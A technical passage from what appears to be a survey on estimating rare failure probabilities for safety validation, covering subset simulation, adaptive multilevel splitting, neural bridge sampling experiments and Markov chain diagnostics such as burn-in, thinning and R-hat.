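If the $N$ samples at a level were independent, the relative variance of the estimated factor would be $(1-p_0)/(Np_0)$, as in direct Monte Carlo. Correlation within the chains multiplies it by $1+\gamma$, where the *correlation factor* is

$$\gamma = 2\sum_{k=1}^{1/p_0-1}(1-kp_0)\,\rho_k$$

and $\rho_k$ is the correlation, $k$ steps apart, between indicators of whether a state lies below the next threshold. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the spectral gap.) The relative variances of independent factors add up when they are small. For $m$ levels with an average correlation factor $\bar\gamma$, the squared relative error is therefore

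$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{m(1-p_0)}{Np_0}\,(1+\bar\gamma) .$$

Take $p = 10^{-6}$, $p_0 = 0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, so that $m = 6$. The first level needs 1,000 simulations. Each of the other five needs 900, because its 100 seeds already have results, for a total of 5,500. With independent samples, $\delta^2 = 6 \times 0.9/100 = 0.054$ and the relative error is 0.23. A correlation factor of 3 doubles it to 0.46. (Counting the first level as independent, which it is, lowers this to 0.43.)

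| Correlation factor | Relative error with 5,500 simulations | Direct Monte Carlo runs for the same error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.23 | 18.5 million |
| 3 | 0.46 | 4.6 million |
| 9 | 0.73 | 1.9 million |

With 5,500 simulations, direct Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 1,350%. Subset simulation's advantage grows as failures become rarer. For $p = 10^{-12}$, it needs twice as many levels and twice as many samples per level to keep the same error, so it needs four times as many simulations in total, while direct Monte Carlo needs a million times as many.

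The choice of $p_0$ matters little. For a fixed total budget, the formula gives the smallest relative error near $p_0 = 0.2$, but the error at 0.1 is only about 5% higher. Zuev and colleagues find that values from 0.1 to 0.3 work about equally well, assuming that $\bar\gamma$ does not change with $p_0$.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every seed is drawn from the right distribution, so the chains need no burn-in. This assumption holds for the first seeds, apart from a small effect of choosing the threshold from the same samples. Later seeds follow the right distribution only as closely as the samples they were selected from.

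The formula also treats different chains as uncorrelated. Zuev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail because the seeds may be dependent. Chains of ten states cannot have a correlation factor above 9, so in the example above the formula cannot give an error above 0.73, however badly the chains mix. If the chains do not move at all, the true error is far higher, because the first threshold leaves 100 distinct trajectories, the second leaves ten, and the third leaves only copies of one.

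Errors at different levels may also be correlated, since an unlucky set of seeds affects every later level. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, derives the general approximation

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_{i,j}\delta_i\,\delta_j\,\mathrm{corr}(\hat p_i,\hat p_j),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the relative error of the estimated factor $\hat p_i$. With independent levels, only the terms with $i=j$ remain. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the six values of 0.19 in the example with $\gamma = 3$ would simply add up to 1.14 instead of combining to 0.46.

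Repeating the whole algorithm shows how much correlation between samples matters. Zuev and colleagues compared the spread of estimates from 50 independent runs with the error computed from a single run as if its samples were independent. They tested a linear problem with 1,000 dimensions and a six-story steel frame in a simulated earthquake driven by 1,001 random numbers.

| Problem | Samples per level | Error from one run, ignoring correlation | Error over 50 runs |
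| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, $p = 0.001$ | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Steel frame, $p \approx 0.009$ | 500 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Steel frame, $p \approx 0.009$ | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Steel frame, $p \approx 0.009$ | 2,000 | 0.095 | 0.13 |

The actual errors were 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the error estimates that ignored correlation. The linear result corresponds to an average correlation factor of about 1.9, so assuming a factor of 3 is not especially pessimistic. But these failures are much more common than one in a million, and both problems are easier than a traffic simulation with several ways to crash.

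Even a correct relative error doesn't justify a normal interval. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard two-dimensional example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal. For an estimate of $10^{-6}$ with a relative error of 0.46, the 95% interval runs from about $0.1\times10^{-6}$ to $1.9\times10^{-6}$ if the estimate is treated as normal, and from about $0.4\times10^{-6}$ to $2.4\times10^{-6}$ if its logarithm is. The normal interval puts the upper end too low, and that end matters most for a safety argument.

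### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Subset simulation discards 90% of its samples at each threshold. Adaptive multilevel splitting can discard as few as one at a time. It also offers another way to refill a level when the simulator can resume from a saved state. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe this version for molecular simulation. Translated to validation, the steps are:

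1. Simulate $n$ independent runs and record the smallest distance to failure that each one reaches.
2. Set the level at the $k$-th largest of these distances. Remove all runs that never got closer than that, including any ties.
3. Replace each removed run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor first got closer than the level. From there, continue the simulation with fresh disturbances from the nominal distribution.
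4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches failure. Multiply the shares of runs that survived each round by the share that fail at the end.

The copied part of a run needs no new simulation, but the saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as the driving software's memory. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) likewise requires that, for splitting in wireless networks, the simulator be able to resume from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. If the only random inputs are the other cars' starting positions, the copies will all repeat the original run.

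In that case the algorithm can use MCMC instead. It copies a survivor's entire disturbance trajectory and moves the copy with several Metropolis steps, rejecting any trajectory above the current level. Subset simulation is close to this version with $k = (1-p_0)n$.

The error has a simple form in an ideal case where each replacement is an independent draw from the trajectories below the level and $k=1$. For a trajectory $x$, let $y$ be minus the logarithm of the nominal probability of a distance no larger than $d(x)$. If the distance has a continuous distribution on safe runs, $y$ behaves like an exponential variable with mean 1 until it reaches failure at $\ln(1/p)$. The smallest of $n$ such variables rises by $1/n$ on average with each replacement, so the number of replacements $J$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $n\ln(1/p)$. It follows that

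$$E\Big[\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{J}\Big] = p, \qquad \delta^2 = p^{-1/n}-1 \approx \frac{\ln(1/p)}{n} .$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$, 5,500 simulations are enough for $n \approx 370$ trajectories and give a relative error of about 0.19, slightly below the 0.23 for subset simulation with independent samples. With ten Metropolis steps per replacement, the same number of simulations is enough for only about 40 trajectories, and the error rises to about 0.64 even if ten steps make each copy independent.

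### Bias at finite sample sizes

The first equation above shows that the ideal estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated runs equals $p$ for every $n$. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove the same for any number $k$ of removed samples. Choosing levels from the data therefore need not cause bias.

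Subset simulation usually places each threshold midway between the worst seed and the best discarded sample. With exact independent samples and $N = 1{,}000$, this biases the estimate upward by about 0.5% per threshold, or 2.5% over five. Placing the threshold at the best discarded sample would remove this bias. Correlation between samples in real chains adds further bias. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) puts the total bias at order $1/N$, which is negligible next to a relative error that falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

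Breitung does not accept this reasoning. It relies on large-sample limits without explicit error bounds, and he points out that bias could accumulate from level to level. He calls for extensive numerical studies and says he knows of none. The ideal calculation supports the usual view of adaptive thresholds, but it does not show what happens when the chains mix poorly.

An engineer can avoid the question by choosing the levels in one run and keeping them fixed in a second. If the second run draws its seeds at random from the survivors and moves them with a kernel that preserves the distribution at each level, the product of survivor shares is unbiased for every $N$, even if the chains mix badly. This is a standard property of sequential Monte Carlo, the class of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions. Stopping a level early or late depending on its results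 reintroduces some bias, which López describes as minor.

Bréhier and colleagues prove that splitting with a restartable simulator gives an unbiased estimate even when the levels are chosen during the run. Their result holds for any number of runs, any minimum number of replacements per round, and any function that measures progress towards failure. The implementation must handle ties correctly, which they show matters in discrete time. The theorem covers simulated paths that the algorithm can branch, which they distinguish from the static setting, where MCMC moves whole samples.

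An unbiased algorithm can still give a wrong estimate in nearly every run. Suppose the true value is $10^{-6}$ and an algorithm returns $10^{-8}$ in 99 runs out of 100 and $9.9\times10^{-5}$ in the remaining run. The average is correct, but an engineer who runs it ten times will most likely get ten estimates that agree with each other and are all 100 times too low. Bréhier and colleagues observed a milder form of this "apparent bias" when, with too few repetitions, different measures of progress gave confidence intervals that did not overlap.

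If an estimate $\hat p$ of the failure probability $p$ is unbiased and never negative, it gives a bound on $p$ that holds at any sample size. By Markov's inequality, $\hat p$ exceeds $20p$ at most 5% of the time, so $p \ge \hat p/20$ with 95% confidence. However, this is a lower bound, and a safety case needs an upper bound.

### Finite-sample bounds for sequential Monte Carlo

Marion, Mathews and Schmidler study how many samples such methods need in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators* (2018). For targets with several separated regions, *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022) uses two conditions:

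- The number of Markov steps at each stage must exceed the longest *local* mixing time, which is the time that a chain confined to one region needs to forget its starting point there.
- The number of samples must exceed a bound that grows with the square of the number of stages and with $1/\mu_\star^2$, where $\mu_\star$ is the smallest share of probability that any region holds at any stage.

The first condition is much weaker than those for a single chain, because no chain has to cross between regions. The second requires many samples. With six stages, two regions of equal probability and an error probability of 5%, it requires about 53,000 per stage, even with all other factors in the bound set to one. An engineer would also have to know the regions, their shares and the local mixing times. The bound therefore explains when these methods work but gives no guarantee for a campaign of a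 few thousand simulations.

### When early levels lead away from the main failure region

In subset simulation, a region that contains nearly all failures may hold hardly any of the samples at an earlier level. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that the method assumes the intermediate sets gradually take on the shape of the failure region, and may sample in the wrong direction if they don't. Breitung constructed two-dimensional examples where the method goes wrong, using 500 samples per level and $p_0 = 0.1$.

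In one of them, two independent standard normal disturbances $u_1$ and $u_2$ cause failure if $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The safety margin is the smaller of two functions. One decreases slowly in $u_1$ until 3.5 and then steeply, while the other decreases steeply in $u_2$ until 2 and then slowly. The exact levels are:

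| Probability of the level | Trajectories in the level | Share with $u_1$ above its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-1}$ | $u_1 > 1.65$ or $u_2 > 1.62$ | 49% |
| $10^{-2}$ | $u_1 > 3.73$ or $u_2 > 2.33$ | 1% |
| $10^{-3}$ | $u_1 > 3.81$ or $u_2 > 3.11$ | 7% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $u_1 > 3.89$ or $u_2 > 3.89$ | 50% |
| $3.2\times10^{-5}$ (failure) | $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$ | 99% |

Runs often reach the second level without a seed at $u_1 > 3.73$, because on average only 0.47 of the 500 first-level samples fall there. Even with independent samples, about 62% of runs have no such seed. Most of those runs continue towards $u_2 = 5$ and return about $2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is some 110 times too low. With a correlation factor of 3, the error formula then gives a relative error of about 0.7, and the true probability is still nearly 50 times the upper end of the resulting 95% interval. If the estimator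 is unbiased, the remaining runs must average more than twice the true value to compensate.

More samples solve the problem, but an engineer would need about 21,000 per level, or almost 100,000 simulations in all, to expect 20 samples on the correct side of the bottleneck. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 630,000 simulations to produce 20 failures. Subset simulation then reduces the number of simulations by a factor of about six, whereas the formula for independent samples predicts a factor of about 170.

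Another of Breitung's examples changes the margin without changing the failures. The system fails if $u_1 > 5$ or $u_2 < -4$. With a linear margin for each condition, subset simulation gets about $3.17\times10^{-5}$, which is correct. He reports that replacing the second margin with a logistic curve sends the samples towards $u_1 = 5$ and gives about $2.87\times10^{-7}$. The formula he prints would not do this. Its logistic margin is always below 0.5, while the other margin is around 5 in ordinary runs, so the samples would move towards $u_2 = -4$, which is the correct region. Multiplying the logistic margin by ten does create the problem. Only about 1% of the first level is then on the side with 99% of failures, and more than half of runs with 500 samples have no seed there.

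Breitung also tested a system with four equally likely failure regions. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three in 29 runs, two in 11, and one in the remaining run. He warns that this may lead to systematic underestimation. In this example, missing a region should not distort the estimate of $p$, because the regions are symmetric and have the same conditional probabilities at every level, like the tails of the toy problem. However, the description of how the system fails would be incomplete, and with unequal regions the estimate could also be less accurate.

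A misleading distance to failure can thus distort both subset simulation and a chain run on a smoothed target. For instance, if the distance mostly reflects the gap to the car ahead, early levels fill with tailgating even if most collisions come from failing to detect pedestrians. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, say subset simulation has the advantage of needing less prior knowledge than importance sampling, but add that learning the way from frequent to rare events can get harder as it proceeds. Breitung recommends using subset simulation only when an external method can confirm the result.

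### Uses on driving systems

The best-known early estimate of a commercial driving system's failure rate came from adaptive importance sampling, which gradually shifts the sampling distribution towards failures, rather than from subset simulation. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used this method to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, with two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than standard methods.

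This shows that rare-event methods can work on a complete driving system without access to its internals. But the failures were not very rare. If each simulation covered one mile, $p$ would be about $8\times10^{-4}$, and direct Monte Carlo would reach a relative error of 10% with about 125,000 runs. The result therefore provides little evidence about accuracy when $p$ is near $10^{-6}$.

Ji and colleagues (2025) applied subset simulation to driving, as described in *From Research to Practice*, a review that Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) conducted with 21 practitioners from an automotive company. Ji and colleagues learned a distribution of scenarios from real car-following data, simulated a black-box driving system in those scenarios, and scored each run by risk. They then used subset simulation to estimate the failure probability, with an adaptive MCMC kernel to generate increasingly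 dangerous scenarios. The review reports that this approach made the estimates faster and more accurate, but its summary gives no error figures.

The practitioners said their company already uses similar techniques, including subset simulation and MCMC, in its scenario-based testing. They saw high-dimensional scenario spaces as the main limitation, and noted more generally that even simple driving cases need many parameters. Zuev and colleagues did get relative errors of 0.2 to 0.3 on 1,000-dimensional problems with 1,000 samples per level, but the random inputs in those problems were independent, and the linear problem had a single failure region behind a flat boundary. Scenario parameters learned from traffic are correlated, so an engineer must transform them into independent variables or use another kernel. More parameters also allow more separate kinds of failure, each of which needs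 seeds at every level.

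## How well does neural bridge sampling estimate failure probabilities on a fixed budget?

Subset simulation moves samples towards failure through successive hard thresholds and does not use gradients. Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the thresholds with a smooth penalty so that its chains can follow gradients, and between stages it uses a neural network to reshape the space. Its error theory assumes many samples and fully mixed chains, so the evidence for a fixed budget comes from experiments on six problems.

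### Exponential tilting

The method multiplies the nominal density by a factor that falls exponentially with the distance to failure:

$$\rho_k(x) = e^{-\beta_k d(x)}\,\pi_0(x), \qquad 0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_K .$$

This is *exponential tilting*. At $\beta = 0$ the density is the nominal one, and as $\beta$ grows the tilted distribution approaches the failure distribution. The normalising constant $Z_k$ is the integral of $\rho_k$, so $Z_0 = 1$. As with Gaussian smoothing, $p$ equals $Z_K$ times the probability of failure under the last distribution.

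In the toy problem, the tilted density peaks at $\beta$ and $-\beta$ for any $\beta$ between 0 and 5. About 13% of samples fail at $\beta = 5$ and half fail at $\beta = 10$. Chains cross easily between the two sides in the early stages, since at $\beta = 2$ the density at zero is still 14% of its peak. At $\beta = 10$ the density at zero is $e^{-37.5}$ times the density at the failure boundary, and by then the split of samples between the two tails stays as the earlier stages left it.

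### From one stage to the next

The method begins with $N$ independent simulations from the nominal distribution and then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose the next $\beta$.** Give each current sample the weight $w_i = e^{-(\beta-\beta_k)d(x_i)}$. Take the largest $\beta$ for which the average weight is at least $\alpha$ and the predicted share of failures is at most $s$. This needs no new simulations.
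2. **Resample.** Draw $N$ trajectories with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. **Move the copies.** Apply $T$ HMC steps to each copy, with the new tilted density as the target.
4. **Estimate the ratio** $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$ from the old and new samples.

The loop stops once a share $s$ of the samples fail. The estimate of $p$ is the product of all the ratios and the final share of failures.

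With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, the toy problem takes twelve stages. The first $\beta$ is 0.29, so a run with $|x| = 3$ is 2.4 times as likely to be copied as one with $x = 0$. $\beta$ increases in larger steps as the samples approach failure, and its last three values are 4.59, 7.12 and 10.

The tilt has a kink at the failure boundary, where its slope jumps from $\beta$ to zero. A conference reviewer of the paper by Sinha and colleagues objected that this breaks the reversibility of HMC and wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." The meta-reviewer asked them to address the point, and they reply in their appendix that the chain almost never lands exactly on a kink and that the acceptance test corrects the rest. Their reply seems right. The leapfrog update stays reversible and volume-preserving even where the slope jumps, because each change in momentum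 depends only on the position. The kink can lower the acceptance rate, but it does not change the distribution the chain converges to.

### Bridge sampling

The average weight in step 1 is already an estimate of $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$, but a crude one. It equals $\alpha$ by construction at every stage except possibly the last, and it uses only the old samples. Bridge sampling also uses the new samples, by comparing both distributions with a third one that lies between them. Sinha and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two densities, which here is simply the tilt halfway between the two values of $\beta$. With $\Delta = \beta_k - \beta_{k-1}$,

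$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{E_{k-1}\big[e^{-\Delta d(x)/2}\big]}{E_k\big[e^{\Delta d(x)/2}\big]} ,$$

where $E_k$ is the mean under stage $k$. The numerator is the ratio of the halfway constant to $Z_{k-1}$, the denominator is its ratio to $Z_k$, and the halfway constant cancels.

The accuracy depends on how much neighboring distributions overlap. The relevant measure is the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*

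$$G_k = \int \sqrt{P_{k-1}(x)\,P_k(x)}\;dx ,$$

where $P_k$ is the normalised density at stage $k$. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no region. With $N$ independent draws from each side, the relative mean-square error of one ratio is about $\frac{2}{N}\big(\frac{1}{G_k^2}-1\big)$.

### Warping by normalising flows

Adding stages would increase the overlap, but each added stage needs more simulations. Warping increases the overlap by changing coordinates. Suppose one distribution is standard normal and the next is the same distribution shifted to have mean 3. Then $1/G^2$ is about 9.5. If the engineer subtracts 3 from every sample of the second distribution, the two coincide and the error in the estimated ratio disappears. An invertible change of coordinates leaves a normalising constant unchanged as long as the density includes the corresponding volume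 factor.

Sinha and colleagues learn the change of coordinates with a *normalising flow*, an invertible neural network whose volume factor is easy to compute. At each stage, they train a flow to turn the current samples into standard normal ones. If two stages both look standard normal after warping, they overlap almost completely. HMC also works in the warped coordinates, where a long curved region becomes rounder. A badly trained flow, like an inaccurate surrogate, makes the chain less efficient but doesn't change its target.

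Training the flow needs no new simulations, but the warped bridge estimate needs $2N$ more per stage because it evaluates each density at points that came from the other stage. The flow also learns only from the samples it gets, so training does not make it cover a failure mode that those samples miss.

### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

The main theorem, Proposition 1, first gives the number of stages. Each full stage makes failures $1/\alpha$ times more common, so the number of stages is $K_0 = \lfloor \log p/\log\alpha \rfloor$, plus one if $p/\alpha^{K_0}$ is still below $s$. For the estimator without warping, it then gives the relative mean-square error as

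$$\frac2N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{1}{G_k^2}-1\Big) - \frac2N\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\frac{G_{k-1,k+1}}{G_k\,G_{k+1}}-1\Big) + \frac{1-s}{sN} ,$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $1/N$. Here $G_{k-1,k+1}$ is the overlap between distributions two stages apart. The second sum appears because each set of samples serves in two consecutive ratios, and the last term is the error of the final share of failures. If $1/G_k^2 \le D$ at every stage and $s \ge 1/3$, the whole expression is at most $2KD/N$. For the warped estimator, the overlaps between warped distributions replace the $G$'s.

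The rule for choosing $\beta$ bounds $D$ for the unwarped method. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and average at least $\alpha$, so $G_k^2 \ge \alpha$ and $D$ is at most $1/\alpha$, or 3.3 for $\alpha = 0.3$.

For the toy problem with $N = 1{,}000$, $T = 8$ and $K = 12$ stages, the unwarped method uses $N(1+KT) = 97{,}000$ simulator queries, and warping adds $2KN = 24{,}000$. The full formula gives a relative mean-square error of 0.0047, equivalent to a relative error of 7%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 370 million simulations to match that accuracy. The simple bound on the relative mean-square error is 0.08, which is 17 times too high and equivalent to a relative error of 28%. With $N = 100$, the unwarped method would use 9,700 queries and the full formula would give a relative error of 22%.

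Sinha and colleagues count a simulation together with its gradient as a single query, so these budgets understate the computing time.

The proposition holds in the limit of large $N$ and large $T$. The proof assumes that the samples at each stage are independent draws from exactly the right distribution, which after resampling requires that copies no longer depend on the sample they came from. It also treats the chosen values of $\beta$ as constants. For the warped version, it further assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues admit can be hard for deep networks. None of these assumptions comes with an estimate of how large $N$ or $T$ must be, so the calculation for $N = 100$ is a forecast for an ideal sampler.

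### What theory exists for a finite number of samples

Results from a neighboring field hold for any $N$ but still assume a perfect sampler. *Approximation algorithms for the normalizing constant of Gibbs distributions* (2012) introduced the *paired product estimator*, which uses the same two averages as the unwarped bridge but draws separate samples for the numerators and the denominators. According to *Simple parallel estimation of the partition ratio for Gibbs distributions* (2025), the product of the numerators and the product of the denominators each have relative variance at most $(e^{\kappa}-1)/N$, given $N$ independent draws per average and values of $\beta$ fixed in advance. Here $\kappa$ is the sum of $\log(1/G_k^2)$ over the stages, which *Near-Optimal Parallel Approximate Counting via Sampling* (2026) calls the curvature of the schedule.

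For the twelve stages of the toy problem, $\kappa$ is about 0.95. With $N = 1{,}000$, the estimate of $Z_K$ is within a factor of 1.7 of the true value with probability at least 95%, by Chebyshev's inequality. This bound holds at finite sample sizes, but an engineer with a real simulator knows neither $\kappa$ nor how to get exact draws. *Fast Doubly-Adaptive MCMC to Estimate the Gibbs Partition Function* (2021) runs the estimator on Markov chains, but still relies on bounds on the mixing time, though these can be weak.

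*Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026) quantifies the effect of slow mixing for a related estimator that uses an optimal weighting instead of the geometric mean. With independent draws, a sample size inversely proportional to the overlap is enough, and in the worst case necessary. If the draws on one side come from a reversible Markov chain started from its target distribution, the required sample size also grows in proportion to one over the spectral gap, which is a factor of about 50 for the two-tail chain's gap of 0.02. The theorem does not apply directly to neural bridge sampling, which runs many short chains instead of one long one, but it does show that good overlap can't make up for a slow chain.

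Sinha and colleagues also point out that an engineer can estimate every quantity in their error formula from the samples of a single run. For the unwarped method, the recorded weights average at least $\alpha$ whether or not the chains have mixed, so the estimated $G_k^2$ is never below $\alpha$ and the estimated relative mean-square error never exceeds $2K/(\alpha N)$.

Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, describe a similar ceiling in bridge sampling for Bayesian statistics, where the estimated standard error of the logarithm can't go above about 1.05. In one example the estimated error was about 1.0, while repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4.8.

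### The 2020 experiments

Sinha and colleagues compared direct Monte Carlo, adaptive multilevel splitting with MCMC moves, and their own method with and without warping. They describe the budget as 50,000 to 100,000 queries, though the appendix lists 71,000 to 111,000. They used $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, with eight HMC steps per stage with warping and ten without, to keep the amount of computation equal. They tuned these settings on the synthetic problem and kept nearly all of them for the other five problems.

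The problems were:

- **Synthetic.** Two standard normal inputs, with failure when the second is at least 3 and the first is at least 3 in absolute value.
- **MountainCar.** A neural network drives a small car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified that it earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01.
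- **Rocket1 and Rocket2.** Two rockets with different thrusters try to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, described by 100 random numbers.
- **Two racing agents.** AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer steer from images around random tracks with 24 parameters. A run fails if the reward is 150 or less, compared with an average of about 900.

The table gives the squared relative error, averaged over ten trials. The exact values for direct Monte Carlo come from the formula $(1-p)/(pN)$, where $N$ is the number of queries.

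| Problem | $p$ | Queries | Direct Monte Carlo, exact | Direct Monte Carlo, measured | Splitting | Without warping | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | 111,000 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 101,000 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket1 | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | 91,000 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
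| Rocket2 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 71,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 91,000 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | $9.5\times10^{-6}$ | 101,000 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The full method had the lowest error on every problem, but its advantage varied widely. To match its error, direct Monte Carlo would need about 490 times as many simulations on the synthetic problem, about 47 times as many on Rocket1, between 6 and 9 times as many on MountainCar, Rocket2 and WorldModelRacer, and only about twice as many on AttentionAgentRacer.

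### MountainCar

Splitting and the unwarped method both did worse than direct Monte Carlo on MountainCar. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the thin, strongly curved failure region, which makes the chains mix badly. Gradients helped slightly, but only combining them with warping reduced the error to 0.09, which is still a relative error of 31%.

The problem has only two random inputs, the starting position and the starting velocity. The rocket problems have a hundred, yet all three adaptive methods did well on them. In these experiments, the geometry of the failure region mattered more than the number of inputs.

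The comparison with direct Monte Carlo is less reliable than it looks. That method's exact error at 101,000 simulations is 0.62, and ten trials average 0.24 or less only about 4% of the time. Direct Monte Carlo probably did well here by chance, and the two weaker methods were roughly as good.

A budget of 100,000 queries was large enough for the theory's error limits to hold on only three of the six problems. On the synthetic problem and the rockets, the measured errors were below the limit, as they should be when chains mix well. For the two racing agents, they were about 15 and 12 times the corresponding limits. On MountainCar, Proposition 1 limits the error of the unwarped method with ten stages to 0.067, but the measured error was nearly six times that. An engineer who estimated the error from a single unwarped run on MountainCar would have missed this, because that estimate cannot exceed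 0.067 either.

### How much ten trials can establish

If the estimates were normally distributed, one method's error over ten trials would have to be nearly four times another's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Skewed estimates need a larger gap. By this standard, the full method clearly beat the version without warping on the synthetic problem and WorldModelRacer, and narrowly beat it on MountainCar and Rocket2. The two were indistinguishable on Rocket1. The full method's advantage over splitting is convincing for MountainCar and the racing agents, but not for the rockets or the synthetic problem.

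The true values are also uncertain. For MountainCar and the rockets, Sinha and colleagues estimated them from 50 million direct simulations, which gives relative errors of at most about 4%. One reviewer said that even 50 million is not many for complicated problems. A racing simulation could take a minute, so they ran only 2 million of those, which produced about 50 failures for AttentionAgentRacer and 19 for WorldModelRacer. The relative errors are therefore about 14% and 23%.

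For this reason, the table's figures for the racing agents measure only how much the ten estimates varied. A failure mode that all ten trials missed would not show up in them. AttentionAgentRacer has two separate failure modes at a milder threshold, according to the paper's analysis.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that their method clearly shows that WorldModelRacer is the safer agent. A single run of each agent would not be enough to show this, because with relative errors of 48% and 35%, the two failure probabilities differ by only about 1.2 standard deviations. Averaging ten runs reduces the random error enough to separate them, but takes about a million queries per agent. For Rocket1, however, one run is enough to distinguish a failure probability of $2.3\times10^{-5}$ from the design target of $10^{-5}$.

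None of the experiments used a budget of a few thousand queries. With ten stages and eight HMC steps, 5,000 queries allow only about 50 samples per stage. The flow, a neural network with hundreds of hidden units, would have to learn the shape of each distribution from those samples.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have independently replicated these results. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes the method as giving better estimates than direct Monte Carlo or splitting, but only in a review of related work. In 2024, Delecki and colleagues instead built importance sampling proposals that depend on the simulated state. They report an empirical bias under 10% and a variance at least two times lower than their baselines', with a relatively small number of samples. A direct test of neural bridge sampling with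 similarly few samples would need a problem with a known failure probability, several hundred repeated runs, and a count of the runs whose error estimates cover the true value.

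## Can a user tell from a finite run that the estimate is wrong?

Many bad runs are easy to catch, but the hardness results described earlier rule out an efficient test that works for every chain. Common diagnostics compare parts of the output with one another, so they can detect a chain that is still drifting or two chains that give different results, but not a failure mode that no chain has visited.

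### Burn-in and thinning

Every chain needs its own burn-in, which takes up a larger share of a shorter chain. Discarding 200 states from each chain removes 2% of the samples from one 10,000-step chain, but 20% from ten 1,000-step chains.

Skipping it is also risky with short chains. If ten runs of 1,000 steps all start on the right in the two-tail chain that changes sides with probability 0.01 per step, their average has the same bias as each run, 0.025. That is half the average's standard deviation of about 0.05. One run of 10,000 steps has the same standard deviation as the average but a tenth of the bias.

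Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) show that some ways of choosing the burn-in can bias the estimate. For example, a user who discards states until several running averages agree will sometimes stop when the averages agree only by chance. Cowles et al. recommend choosing the burn-in from pilot chains and basing the estimate on a separate long chain. Because the pilot chains share the same simulation budget, they leave fewer simulations for the long chain.

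Thinning keeps only every tenth or hundredth state, to make the remaining ones less correlated. It seldom improves an estimate, because the discarded states still carried some information. For the two-tail chain, 10,000 states have an effective sample size of 101. Keeping every tenth state leaves it at 100.7, and keeping every hundredth lowers it to 77.

*Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (2015) finds that thinning is worthwhile when evaluating the quantity of interest takes at least about as long as advancing the chain. In failure sampling, the simulation that advances the chain usually provides that quantity too. But thinning makes sense if each recorded failure then needs a slow check, such as a rerun in a more detailed simulator.

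Thinning can also hide problems. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a standard statistical model, discarded the first half of each and kept every 200th state of the rest. The usual numerical diagnostics then looked fine, but the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the estimate from a better formulation of the model. All four chains had failed to explore the same narrow region.

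### Several chains and the R-hat statistic

Users have long disagreed about whether to run one chain or several. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) argues for one long run, which needs only one burn-in. Gelman (2023) describes a standard workflow with at least three chains, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four. For failure sampling, the case for several chains is stronger, since a single chain stuck in one mode can look stable.

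The most widely used comparison between chains is $\hat R$ (R-hat). The user cuts each chain in half, which gives $M$ half-chains of $N$ states, and computes the mean $\bar f_m$ and variance $s_m^2$ of some quantity $f$ in each. With $\bar f$ as the overall mean,

$$W=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M s_m^2,\qquad \frac BN=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^M(\bar f_m-\bar f)^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac BN}{W}} .$$

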